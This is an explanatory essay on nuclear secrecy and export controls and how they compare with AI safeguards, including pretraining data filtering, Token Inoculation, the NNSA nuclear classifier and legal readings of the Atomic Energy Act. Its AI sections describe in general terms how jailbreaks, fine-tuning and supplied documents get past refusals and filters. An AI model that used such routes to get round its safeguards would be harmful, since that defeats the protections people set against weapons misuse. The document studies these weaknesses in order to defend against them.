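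The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), it is the most comprehensive such agreement the United States has with any country. It covers atomic weapons, nuclear threat reduction and naval propulsion, and lets the two states exchange materials, equipment, and both classified and controlled unclassified information. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes its aim of improving each side's "atomic weapon design, development, and fabrication capability". Britain soon built a version of an American thermonuclear warhead. A 1959 amendment extended the agreement from information to nuclear materials and equipment. The provisions added in 1959 had to be renewed about every ten years until a 2024 amendment removed the end date, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United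 Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament argues in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* that this indefinite collaboration violates the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty bans nuclear states from helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, but it does not clearly ban nuclear states from giving each other information. The campaign has a better argument in the treaty's separate duty to negotiate toward disarmament, which is hard to reconcile with an open-ended plan to improve warheads.

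France got less official help. Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, reported in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 that American officials had been giving French weapon designers "negative guidance" since the 1970s. The French described their work, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. This was meant to respect the ban on handing over Restricted Data, but telling designers that an approach is wrong also gives them information.

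### Know-how that crosses borders

Governments also try to control technology that companies sell abroad for civilian use. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines, first published in 1978, list nuclear equipment and materials that members should export only under conditions such as international inspection. In 1992 the group added a second list for goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

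The guidelines also cover "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This includes drawings and training from an engineer, but not basic scientific research or information already in the public domain. The guidelines are not a treaty, so each government has to enforce them through its own export laws, and the group cannot punish a member that fails to.

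American law goes further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may help to produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without authorization from the secretary of energy. The Department of Energy's regulations, known as Part 810, give general permission for much civilian work with a list of trusted countries. Companies need individual permission to work with other countries, and to share enrichment technology with anyone. The rules can also apply inside the United States when a company shares the technology with a foreign employee. In 2017 a court sentenced the engineer Szuhsiung Ho to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorization.

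These rules can apply even when none of the information is classified. An engineer may be free to read a published paper on reactor fuel but still need permission to spend a month helping a foreign factory apply it. The rules therefore cover some of the tacit knowledge that classification misses, but they work only if the person who has that knowledge, or their employer, obeys them.

After the Soviet collapse, American officials worried that unpaid weapon specialists might sell what they knew. In 1998 the United States and Russia began a program to bring civilian work to Russia's ten closed nuclear cities. According to NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*, the program aimed to shrink the weapons complex faster and reduce the danger that unpaid specialists would spread nuclear know-how.

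### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam in 1972. The firm did work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges developed from Zippe's. Khan had only a limited clearance, but in 1974 his employers let him translate secret German documents on an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned his superiors, who did little. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs, knowing which companies made the parts.

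In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Abdul Qadeer Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the verdict because officials had not served the summons properly. Meanwhile Pakistan had bought much of the equipment for its enrichment plant from European firms, some of it legally.

From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 American, British and other officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Libya agreed to give up its weapons program. Libya handed over nuclear weapon design documents, apparently of Chinese origin, which had arrived in an Islamabad tailor's shopping bags. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

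Secrecy failed here at several points. Managers in the Netherlands did not enforce their rules about clearances. Pakistan's government either allowed the sales or failed to notice them, and other countries could not enforce their export laws against Khan in Pakistan. The network also had parts made in countries with weaker controls, including Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls and to outlaw such trade by private groups.

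Khan's centrifuge technology was very valuable to buyers with the people to use it, but of little use to Libya. Iran and North Korea, which had many engineers, went on to build working enrichment plants. Libya spent years and a great deal of money, but inspectors found much of its equipment still in boxes. Libya told the inspectors that it had not tried to use the weapon design.

Investigators found electronic weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked with A. Q. Khan. The Swiss government announced in 2008 that it had destroyed the files, but nobody knows how many copies remain.

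### Private discoveries outside the United States

The "born secret" reading of American law would cover a weapon design that a private citizen worked out alone. Other states' laws cover private work in different ways.

| Country | How the law can reach information that the state did not produce |
|---|---|
| Britain | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts what anyone may disclose about nuclear plants, unless it is already public. The patent office can also forbid publication of an invention. |
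| France | Criminal penalties for disclosing defence secrets depend on an official having classified the information. |
| Russia | The 1993 law lets officials classify information that belongs to companies or citizens, with compensation under a contract. |
| Israel | The penal code protects information whose content must stay secret for the security of the state, whether or not anyone has marked it. |
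| China | Courts can convict someone who gives foreigners unmarked information, if that person should have known that it affected national security. |

The Israeli and Chinese rules resemble the American one in that information can be secret before any official has seen it. They are vaguer, because they depend on the interests of the state rather than on a defined subject. An American author can read the definition of Restricted Data and see that a warhead design fits it. The Russian rule resembles a 1998 US Department of Energy regulation, under which a senior official has to classify private information openly and in writing.

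An author's protection also depends on the courts. While the injunction against *The Progressive* was in force, the magazine could appeal and publish its objections. Igor Sutyagin, an arms control researcher in Moscow with no access to classified files, sold a British company analyses of Russian military technology that he said he had drawn from newspapers and other open sources. Prosecutors said the company was a front for American intelligence. In 2004, after a closed trial, a court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

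## Removing dangerous knowledge from AI training data

Nuclear secrecy laws deter people from writing, selling or publishing restricted information by threatening to punish them. This deterrent doesn't work on a language model, which may explain anything it has learned to a user who finds the right way to ask. Developers usually address this by training the model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining. Data filtering removes dangerous information from the pretraining data to keep the model from learning it.

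Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, and users regularly find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other checks, such as the classifier for nuclear conversations that Anthropic, which makes Claude, built with the US government. These checks do not protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the checks out. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text of their choice, and a short run is often enough to undo the refusals. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it stops producing certain knowledge, but fine-tuning quickly brings the knowledge back.

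*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), filtering training data is unusually durable because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. Someone can still teach the model what it missed, however, so most experiments on filtering measure how much teaching this takes.

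### The early case for exclusion

The forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training* made an early case for the idea. It dealt mainly with computer security, and proposed leaving out known vulnerabilities, methods of exploiting them and attackers' tools. It mentioned nuclear energy as another subject developers might want to exclude, but did not discuss it further.

Most legitimate users never need to write an attack, and the author thought the material was narrow enough that a model trained without it would be about as good at everything else, so companies would have little reason to keep it. Security testers or armed forces who wanted it could train their own narrow models. The filter did not have to be perfect, because models needed many examples to learn from and would learn little from a few missed documents. A criminal would have to train an advanced model, or obtain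 one and fine-tune it, and both take skill, money and time. The author also hoped that voluntary filtering would become a norm and then an easy first subject for regulation. The author did not claim that filtering would eliminate the risks of near-term models or do much about superintelligent ones.

One reader objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code, and that hurried users would put the code online anyway. The author replied that the data should keep information about common mistakes and how to avoid them, because programmers need it, but that they do not need to know how attackers exploit the mistakes. The distinction is reasonable, but the filter would have to separate documents about the same flaw by what each would help a reader do. That is harder than recognizing a topic, so the author's view that such material is "easy to detect" looks optimistic.

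### The arithmetic of a filter

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when nearly all the documents it screens are harmless. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 0.1 percent are hazardous. The filter catches 95 percent of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
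| Removed | 95,000 | 999,000 |
| Left in the training data | 5,000 | 98,901,000 |

About 91 percent of the removed documents are harmless. A filter for dangerous biology mostly makes its mistakes on related material, such as virology textbooks and papers on vaccines, so losing 1 percent of the harmless text this way matters more than losing a random 1 percent, which would have little effect. If the collection contained two million harmless documents on biology and all the false alarms fell among them, the filter would remove half of them from the training data.

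The 5,000 hazardous documents that the filter misses make up about one in 20,000 of those that remain. By the forum author's reasoning, a model would learn little from so few. This is less reassuring if the missed documents have something in common, for example if most are in a language that the filter handles poorly.

A developer can keep many of the harmless documents by running a second filter on everything the first one flagged and removing only what both flag. If the second filter has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, the two together remove only 9,990 harmless documents. But the second filter also releases 4,750 hazardous ones, so 9,750 in total stay in the training data. Real filters would probably do worse, because different filters often misclassify the same documents.

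To measure a real filter's error rates, developers need a sample of correctly labeled documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at scale as a critical challenge.

### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public test of filtering appeared in August 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes this work by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers tried to remove a stand-in for real weapons information, biology that is harmless in itself but close to what an attacker would want to know. They took it from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by specialists, and from a matching collection of 24,453 documents.

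Their pipeline worked as follows:

1. A language model read the 24,453 documents and listed their key terms. The resulting blocklist has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the project.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them passed without further review. These made up 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents.
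3. A filter classifier could then read the flagged documents and estimate how likely each one was to be hazardous. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labeled examples. It removed documents that scored above a set threshold and returned the others to the training data.

The word search took little computing power and left less than a tenth of the documents for the classifier to process, so filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model.

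The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last 50 billion tokens came in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the "Strong Filter" model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the main data and 9.36 percent of the final-phase data. For the "Weak Filter" model, they filtered the main data the same way but used the classifier to review the final-phase data, removing 4.96 percent of it.

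The classifier cleared almost half of the final-phase documents that the blocklist had flagged. If its classifications were correct, using the blocklist alone would remove nearly one harmless document for every hazardous one. The researchers accepted this because they preferred removing too much to missing hazardous documents.

Measuring the effect was difficult because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions. Guessing scores 25 percent, and the researchers trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple choice. "Circuit breaking," a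 safeguard added after training that scrambles how a model processes hazardous text, lowered those scores slightly more. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers next fine-tuned the models on the hazard-related documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining, whereas earlier researchers had needed at most several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text weakened circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

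As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, this is a fairly small amount of retraining, about one eighteen-hundredth of the text on which the models first learned. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding the right text. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and a collection of dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble. This difficulty protects a model only as long as nobody else has made such a collection. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they had filtered out. This was sensible, because an effective filter also gathers the hazardous material in one place.

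The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject to the training text. They hoped it would make the facts harder to learn later, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They list other limits of their work:

- The models handled only text, had no training in following instructions, and were weaker than other models of their size.
- Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows facts, not whether it could help someone carry out an attack.
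- Other attackers might find better methods, so the tests show only a minimum of what an attacker could recover.
- Filtering appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. In other teams' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior.

### What AI companies have tried

Several large AI companies say they filter their training data but publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had filtered an open-weight model's training data, especially to remove "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

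In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six ways of finding this information, from matching a list of names to having a large language model judge each document against written rules.

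Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless examples. The large model did best on these, scoring 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed documents and false alarms. A much smaller model, trained on labeled examples, scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers had the small one read everything and tried adding the large one as a second step. Adding it made the filter useless, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A developer who looked only at the test scores would therefore have chosen the wrong filter. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote.

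The small model worked better by itself. Filtering with it reduced the trained model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss in general knowledge, computer code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of one-third, because guessing gives 25 percent and the trained model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The result is modest, since two-thirds of the lead remained and the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

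Both teams removed whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. This reduced the unwanted ability by the same amount, with less loss of the abilities they wanted to keep. Another approach alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on medical knowledge in a model with one billion parameters. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

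### Models of genes and proteins

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Their developers often release the weights, and several have left viruses out of the training data. The training data for Evo 2, which models genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the excluded viruses. Filtering sequences is simpler than filtering prose because databases record which organism a sequence came from, so nobody has to judge what a document means.

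Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the effect of filtering lasts as models grow. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At every size, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins and about as good on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. The largest unfiltered model was also better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models got 99 percent of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36 percent for viral ones.

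Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so retraining might be a serious obstacle for much larger models. But an attacker could easily find the data, since most of it is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering protein models is moderately effective but does not last.

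### Grading biological data by hazard

If an attacker can cheaply retrain a model, controlling the data needed for retraining becomes more important. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose grading biological data by how much it would help an AI model learn something dangerous. They define five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data in general terms |
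|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Data on the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread and survive |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist treatment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones |

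The controls become stricter with each level. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer where the data stays, and could take away only results that someone had checked. The restrictions would apply to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. They would do little to restrict the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used.

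More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), they endorsed a framework for certain biological data, but their endorsement seems to have been more general. The *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) builds on their call for controls and recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions.

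The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to its task. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this, since removing some viral families mostly affected the model's predictions for those families. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels would restrict. They say they would have to revise the scheme if models generalize well from limited kinds of data.

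*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but says it might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, which answers most of the objection if officials act within days. However, scientists without prior approval would still not have been able to use studies of related viruses from before the outbreak.

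### Reconstruction and supplied documents

A capable model might work out what a filter removed. Developers can't remove general physics, chemistry and biology without ruining the model for science, and the remaining text also includes news reports and novels that mention dangerous things in passing. People first discovered the dangerous facts from general principles, so a model that reasons well enough could in principle do the same.

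*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes experiments on a simple form of this. In one, researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. So models can combine scattered hints into a fact that no document states. But the model presumably already knew about Paris and only had to recognize it, which is much easier than working out a procedure that appears nowhere in the training text.

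When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, it also got better at predicting mutations in viral proteins. It recovered part of the performance lost to filtering, but remained well behind an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

In several studies, filtering has had a larger effect on larger models, which suggests that larger models don't easily fill in the gaps, at least at the sizes tested. But none of these models had more than about five billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. Filtered models also improve with size, so a very large one could have more dangerous knowledge than a small unfiltered one.

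A model can also use missing information that a user supplies in a request. For this reason, *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect removal would not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and their filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

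The forum author expected it to take some time before models could look up information they lacked. Many AI systems now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the document directly, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing when the document states the answer plainly, as the abstracts in their test did, but less so when the reader needs help understanding a difficult paper. A model that wasn't trained on the subject may explain such a paper badly, in which case filtering would still help, though the test was too easy to show this.

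O'Brien and colleagues and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* both treat filtering as one safeguard among several. In a later forum post, O'Brien wrote that simple measures of this sort might together "buy us some safety". This claim is reasonable for open-weight models, which have few other protections. A company that keeps its weights private has more choices. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could filter the training data and then give approved users a separate database of the missing knowledge.

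### Keeping the knowledge but controlling access

Filtering takes useful knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (July 2026), Lee, Han and Yun proposed Token Inoculation, a method that keeps the knowledge in the model and controls when the model uses it.

One method continues training a finished model on text about a dangerous subject, with a special marker before each sentence that a program rates as hazardous. Fine-tuning on hazardous questions then teaches the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker for the public, so the model refuses their hazardous questions. Users gain nothing by typing the marker themselves, which made the model refuse slightly more often in tests.

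Lee and colleagues argue that a model can refuse more precisely if it has learned the answer it is refusing to give. Their main 14-billion-parameter model originally answered 79.2 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Token Inoculation reduced this to 17.9 percent, which is below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The model's score on general questions and ordinary biology fell only from 79.7 to 74.2. Plain refusal training reduced the WMDP score to 1.9 percent, but the general score fell to 47.9 because the model also refused many harmless questions.

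According to the paper's summary, the method keeps 93 percent of general performance across all the models tested, but in the detailed results two of the five models kept only about 78 percent. The main model also refused 30 percent of ordinary virology questions that required written answers, compared with 48 percent after plain refusal training.

Token Inoculation and data filtering suit different situations. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps the weights private, and they make no claim about someone who has them. A thief who stole the weights would get a model that its developer had deliberately taught to give hazardous answers, whereas a filtered model would need retraining first. But filtering withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from an attacker, so a company that wants to help only the researcher needs another method.

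Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to train a model so that developers can remove dangerous knowledge afterward. Anthropic calls filtering training data "a blunt instrument", because a developer who wants one model with advanced virology and another without it has to train two. With the research company AE Studio, it tested a model that has a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group from the public version and keep it in a version for approved laboratories. Since each group can be kept or deleted independently, four subjects give 16 possible versions from one training run. An open-weight release could leave out all the sensitive groups.

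The researchers' four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, both at removing the ability and at resisting small-scale retraining. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in any version of Claude. The company also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Nuclear physics could be a difficult case, since designing power reactors requires much of the same physics as designing weapons.

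## Applying nuclear secrecy law and testing to AI models

A developer who leaves nuclear physics in a model because reactor engineers need it may violate the Atomic Energy Act. Zhang and Henderson, Princeton researchers in AI and law, argue that the "born secret" reading of the Act already covers language models, so a model that gives a user bomb instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data. The model's sources need not be secret, because it could combine public facts in the way the government objected to in the 1979 *Progressive* case. If people can retrieve the information from an open-weight model, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information there.

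If they are right, the government already has strong powers over AI developers. Prosecutors could charge a company, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block a release. Zhang and Henderson add that the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

### Does a model "communicate"?

The Act's main offence covers anyone who has Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it. A model cannot be prosecuted, so the government would have to show that the developer communicated the data when the model answered. That would be fairly easy if the company knew its model gave out a particular secret and kept offering the model to the public. It would be harder if the model had composed the answer for one user and nobody at the company had seen it. Comparing the developer to a telephone company, which also carries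 secrets without knowing it, helps the developer only partly, because a telephone company doesn't compose the messages it carries.

Communication is easier to prove for an open-weight model, because the company deliberately publishes a file. The offence also covers information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, which is probably broad enough for weights. It is harder to decide whether the weights incorporate a secret. They do in some sense if the model can reproduce a leaked design. If it instead derives the design from general physics each time someone asks, the weights contain about as much of the secret as physics textbooks, which officials do not classify. Real models probably fall between these cases, and what people can retrieve depends on the prompt. Under Zhang and Henderson's test, a file could therefore become secret years after its release because someone had found a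 better way to prompt the model.

They also suggest that if a company can stop a model from revealing secrets, only the model's outputs might be born secret. This confuses the status of information with the offence of communicating it. A secret document stays secret when locked in a safe. Filters affect whether a company communicates Restricted Data. Under the strict reading, weights on private servers would still have the same status as weights on the public web, so engineers without clearances would be handling secret files every day.

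The Department of Energy's 1998 regulation on private information avoids that result. While it remains in force, a developer can reasonably say that its weights are not Restricted Data until the secretary or deputy secretary formally classifies them.

Models also invent false information. The Act's definition of Restricted Data does not require the data to be correct, so a useless weapon design invented by a model might qualify. A prosecutor would still struggle to show that anyone had reason to expect harm from it.

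### What the developer must know

For the lesser of the two communication offences, the developer must have "reason to believe" that the data will harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think a court might easily find that a developer had such reason. In their reading of the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren seemed to assume that the magazine had reason to believe this once he had found the article dangerous. They also quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic recalled warning a year earlier that advanced models might pose real cyber and weapons risks within two to three years, and said it was now "substantially closer to such risks".

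A general warning of this kind, that some future model might be dangerous, is weak evidence because the Act requires that the developer had reason to believe someone *will* misuse the particular data. A test result would be much stronger evidence. If government scientists told a company that its model gave out a weapon secret, and the company released the weights anyway, it could hardly claim ignorance. This creates a bad incentive to avoid careful testing, because the results could be used against a developer that could otherwise say it did not know.

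Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and give developers guidance on testing. They point out that private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large companies but not for smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later. The proposal is sensible, but a precise threshold could itself reveal what is secret, which is an old problem with classification guides.

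### How much the 1979 ruling can support

Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that Warren's ruling is not binding. It also fits language models poorly. Warren did not rely only on the combination of public facts, and he had a fixed text that experts on both sides could read. A model gives different answers to different questions, so a court would have to base an order against releasing it on what someone might someday get it to write.

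The ruling suggests that a judge who hears grave warnings from cabinet members may stop publication before examining the law. A temporary order could delay an open-weight release by months, which may be all the government wants, but it would achieve nothing once people had downloaded the weights.

Zhang and Henderson also worry that the federal Act could override state laws. They say it contains no clause preserving state authority, so a court might find that only the federal government can regulate nuclear information. This might have affected California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. The bill would have made developers liable if a model supplied non-public information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that led directly to mass casualties. However, in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker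 contaminated with plutonium, could seek punitive damages under state law, even though the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety. A state law that only awards damages after a disaster might survive for the same reason.

They end by doubting whether information controls are the right tool at all. They suggest that if an ordinary person with a chatbot could reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps toward a weapon.

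### Classifying AI research

The Atomic Energy Act could also be a pattern for a new law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether the US government could classify AI research findings, including those made outside government, so that publishing them would carry penalties like those for disclosing other secrets. They call the Act a reasonable precedent.

Mark and Scher identify the First Amendment as the main obstacle. It protects academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Classifying a researcher's findings would be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher write that the scheme might depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, poses such a threat. That would be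 difficult, because even Warren had to stretch to call the harm from a hydrogen bomb article immediate. A paper on a cheaper way to train models is further from any harm, since someone would have to use it to train a model and that model would then have to do something terrible.

They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, and read the appeals court as denying protection to code that only instructs a machine. That case is not binding either. If they are right about weights, the government could stop an open-weight release more easily than it could stop Morland's article. They also expect courts to let the government require approval before a developer releases a model, provided the approval process has proper procedures.

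Congress would have to create that system. Mark and Scher cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. The doctrine also counts against using the 1954 Act to control the release of general-purpose models, though it would be less of an obstacle to prosecuting someone over one identifiable weapon secret.

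Mark and Scher mention two signs that nuclear secrecy may have worked: nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and there are no widely publicized reports of a non-state group having one. The shortage of fissile material explains the second fact at least as well as secrecy does. Mark and Scher also compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. If that comparison holds, a government would do better to guard the chips than the algorithms.

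### The nuclear filter classifier

Developers and officials have meanwhile cooperated without settling any of this. Anthropic asked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, to test its Claude models. For a year, NNSA staff working in a secure environment did "red teaming", trying to get dangerous answers from the models.

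NNSA then drew on this experience to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see the list. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels users' conversations with Claude.

Checking the classifier was awkward, because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier, and showed NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

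An indicator can describe the features of a worrying question without giving the answer, so NNSA could share its expertise without handing over a list of secrets. But the classifier only recognizes kinds of conversation. It cannot determine whether Claude's answer is correct or contains Restricted Data, so someone with a clearance still has to judge that.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. All the errors were missed weapons queries, so the 3.8 percent of prompts it got wrong were the same prompts as the 5.2 percent of weapons queries it missed. Weapons queries therefore made up nearly three-quarters of the test, although Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use.

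The perfect score on harmless prompts is less impressive than it sounds for the same reason. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would have roughly a one in eleven chance of making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts. It would also raise about 30,000 false alarms across a million harmless conversations.

The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real Claude traffic. During a period of heavy news from the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had not been told about it. Anthropic reports that the classifier works well in real use but gives no error rates for real conversations.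 The company planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build their own classifiers.

### Can a model reveal secrets it never saw?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's summary of her view, Anthropic's promise is both a magic trick and security theater. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

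Anthropic argues that reactors and weapons rely on the same physics and that more capable models might give users dangerous technical knowledge, so it wants monitoring in place as models improve. This case for the classifier does not depend on Claude having seen secrets.

Khlaaf is right that a test proves little when the model reveals no secrets. The safeguards may have worked, or the model may have had nothing to reveal, and Anthropic's announcement does not say what NNSA's testers found. But her argument is too strong as a general rule. Morland, Hansen and the physicists of the Nth Country Experiment all worked out much about weapon design from open sources. A model that reasons well enough could do the same, though neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic has published evidence on whether Claude can.

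A stronger version of her objection is that even a perfect classifier would protect only a small part of what a weapons program needs.

### The ATOMIC Act

Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA is voluntary. In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed requiring something similar of all the largest developers. Their *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct NNSA, through the secretary of energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program.

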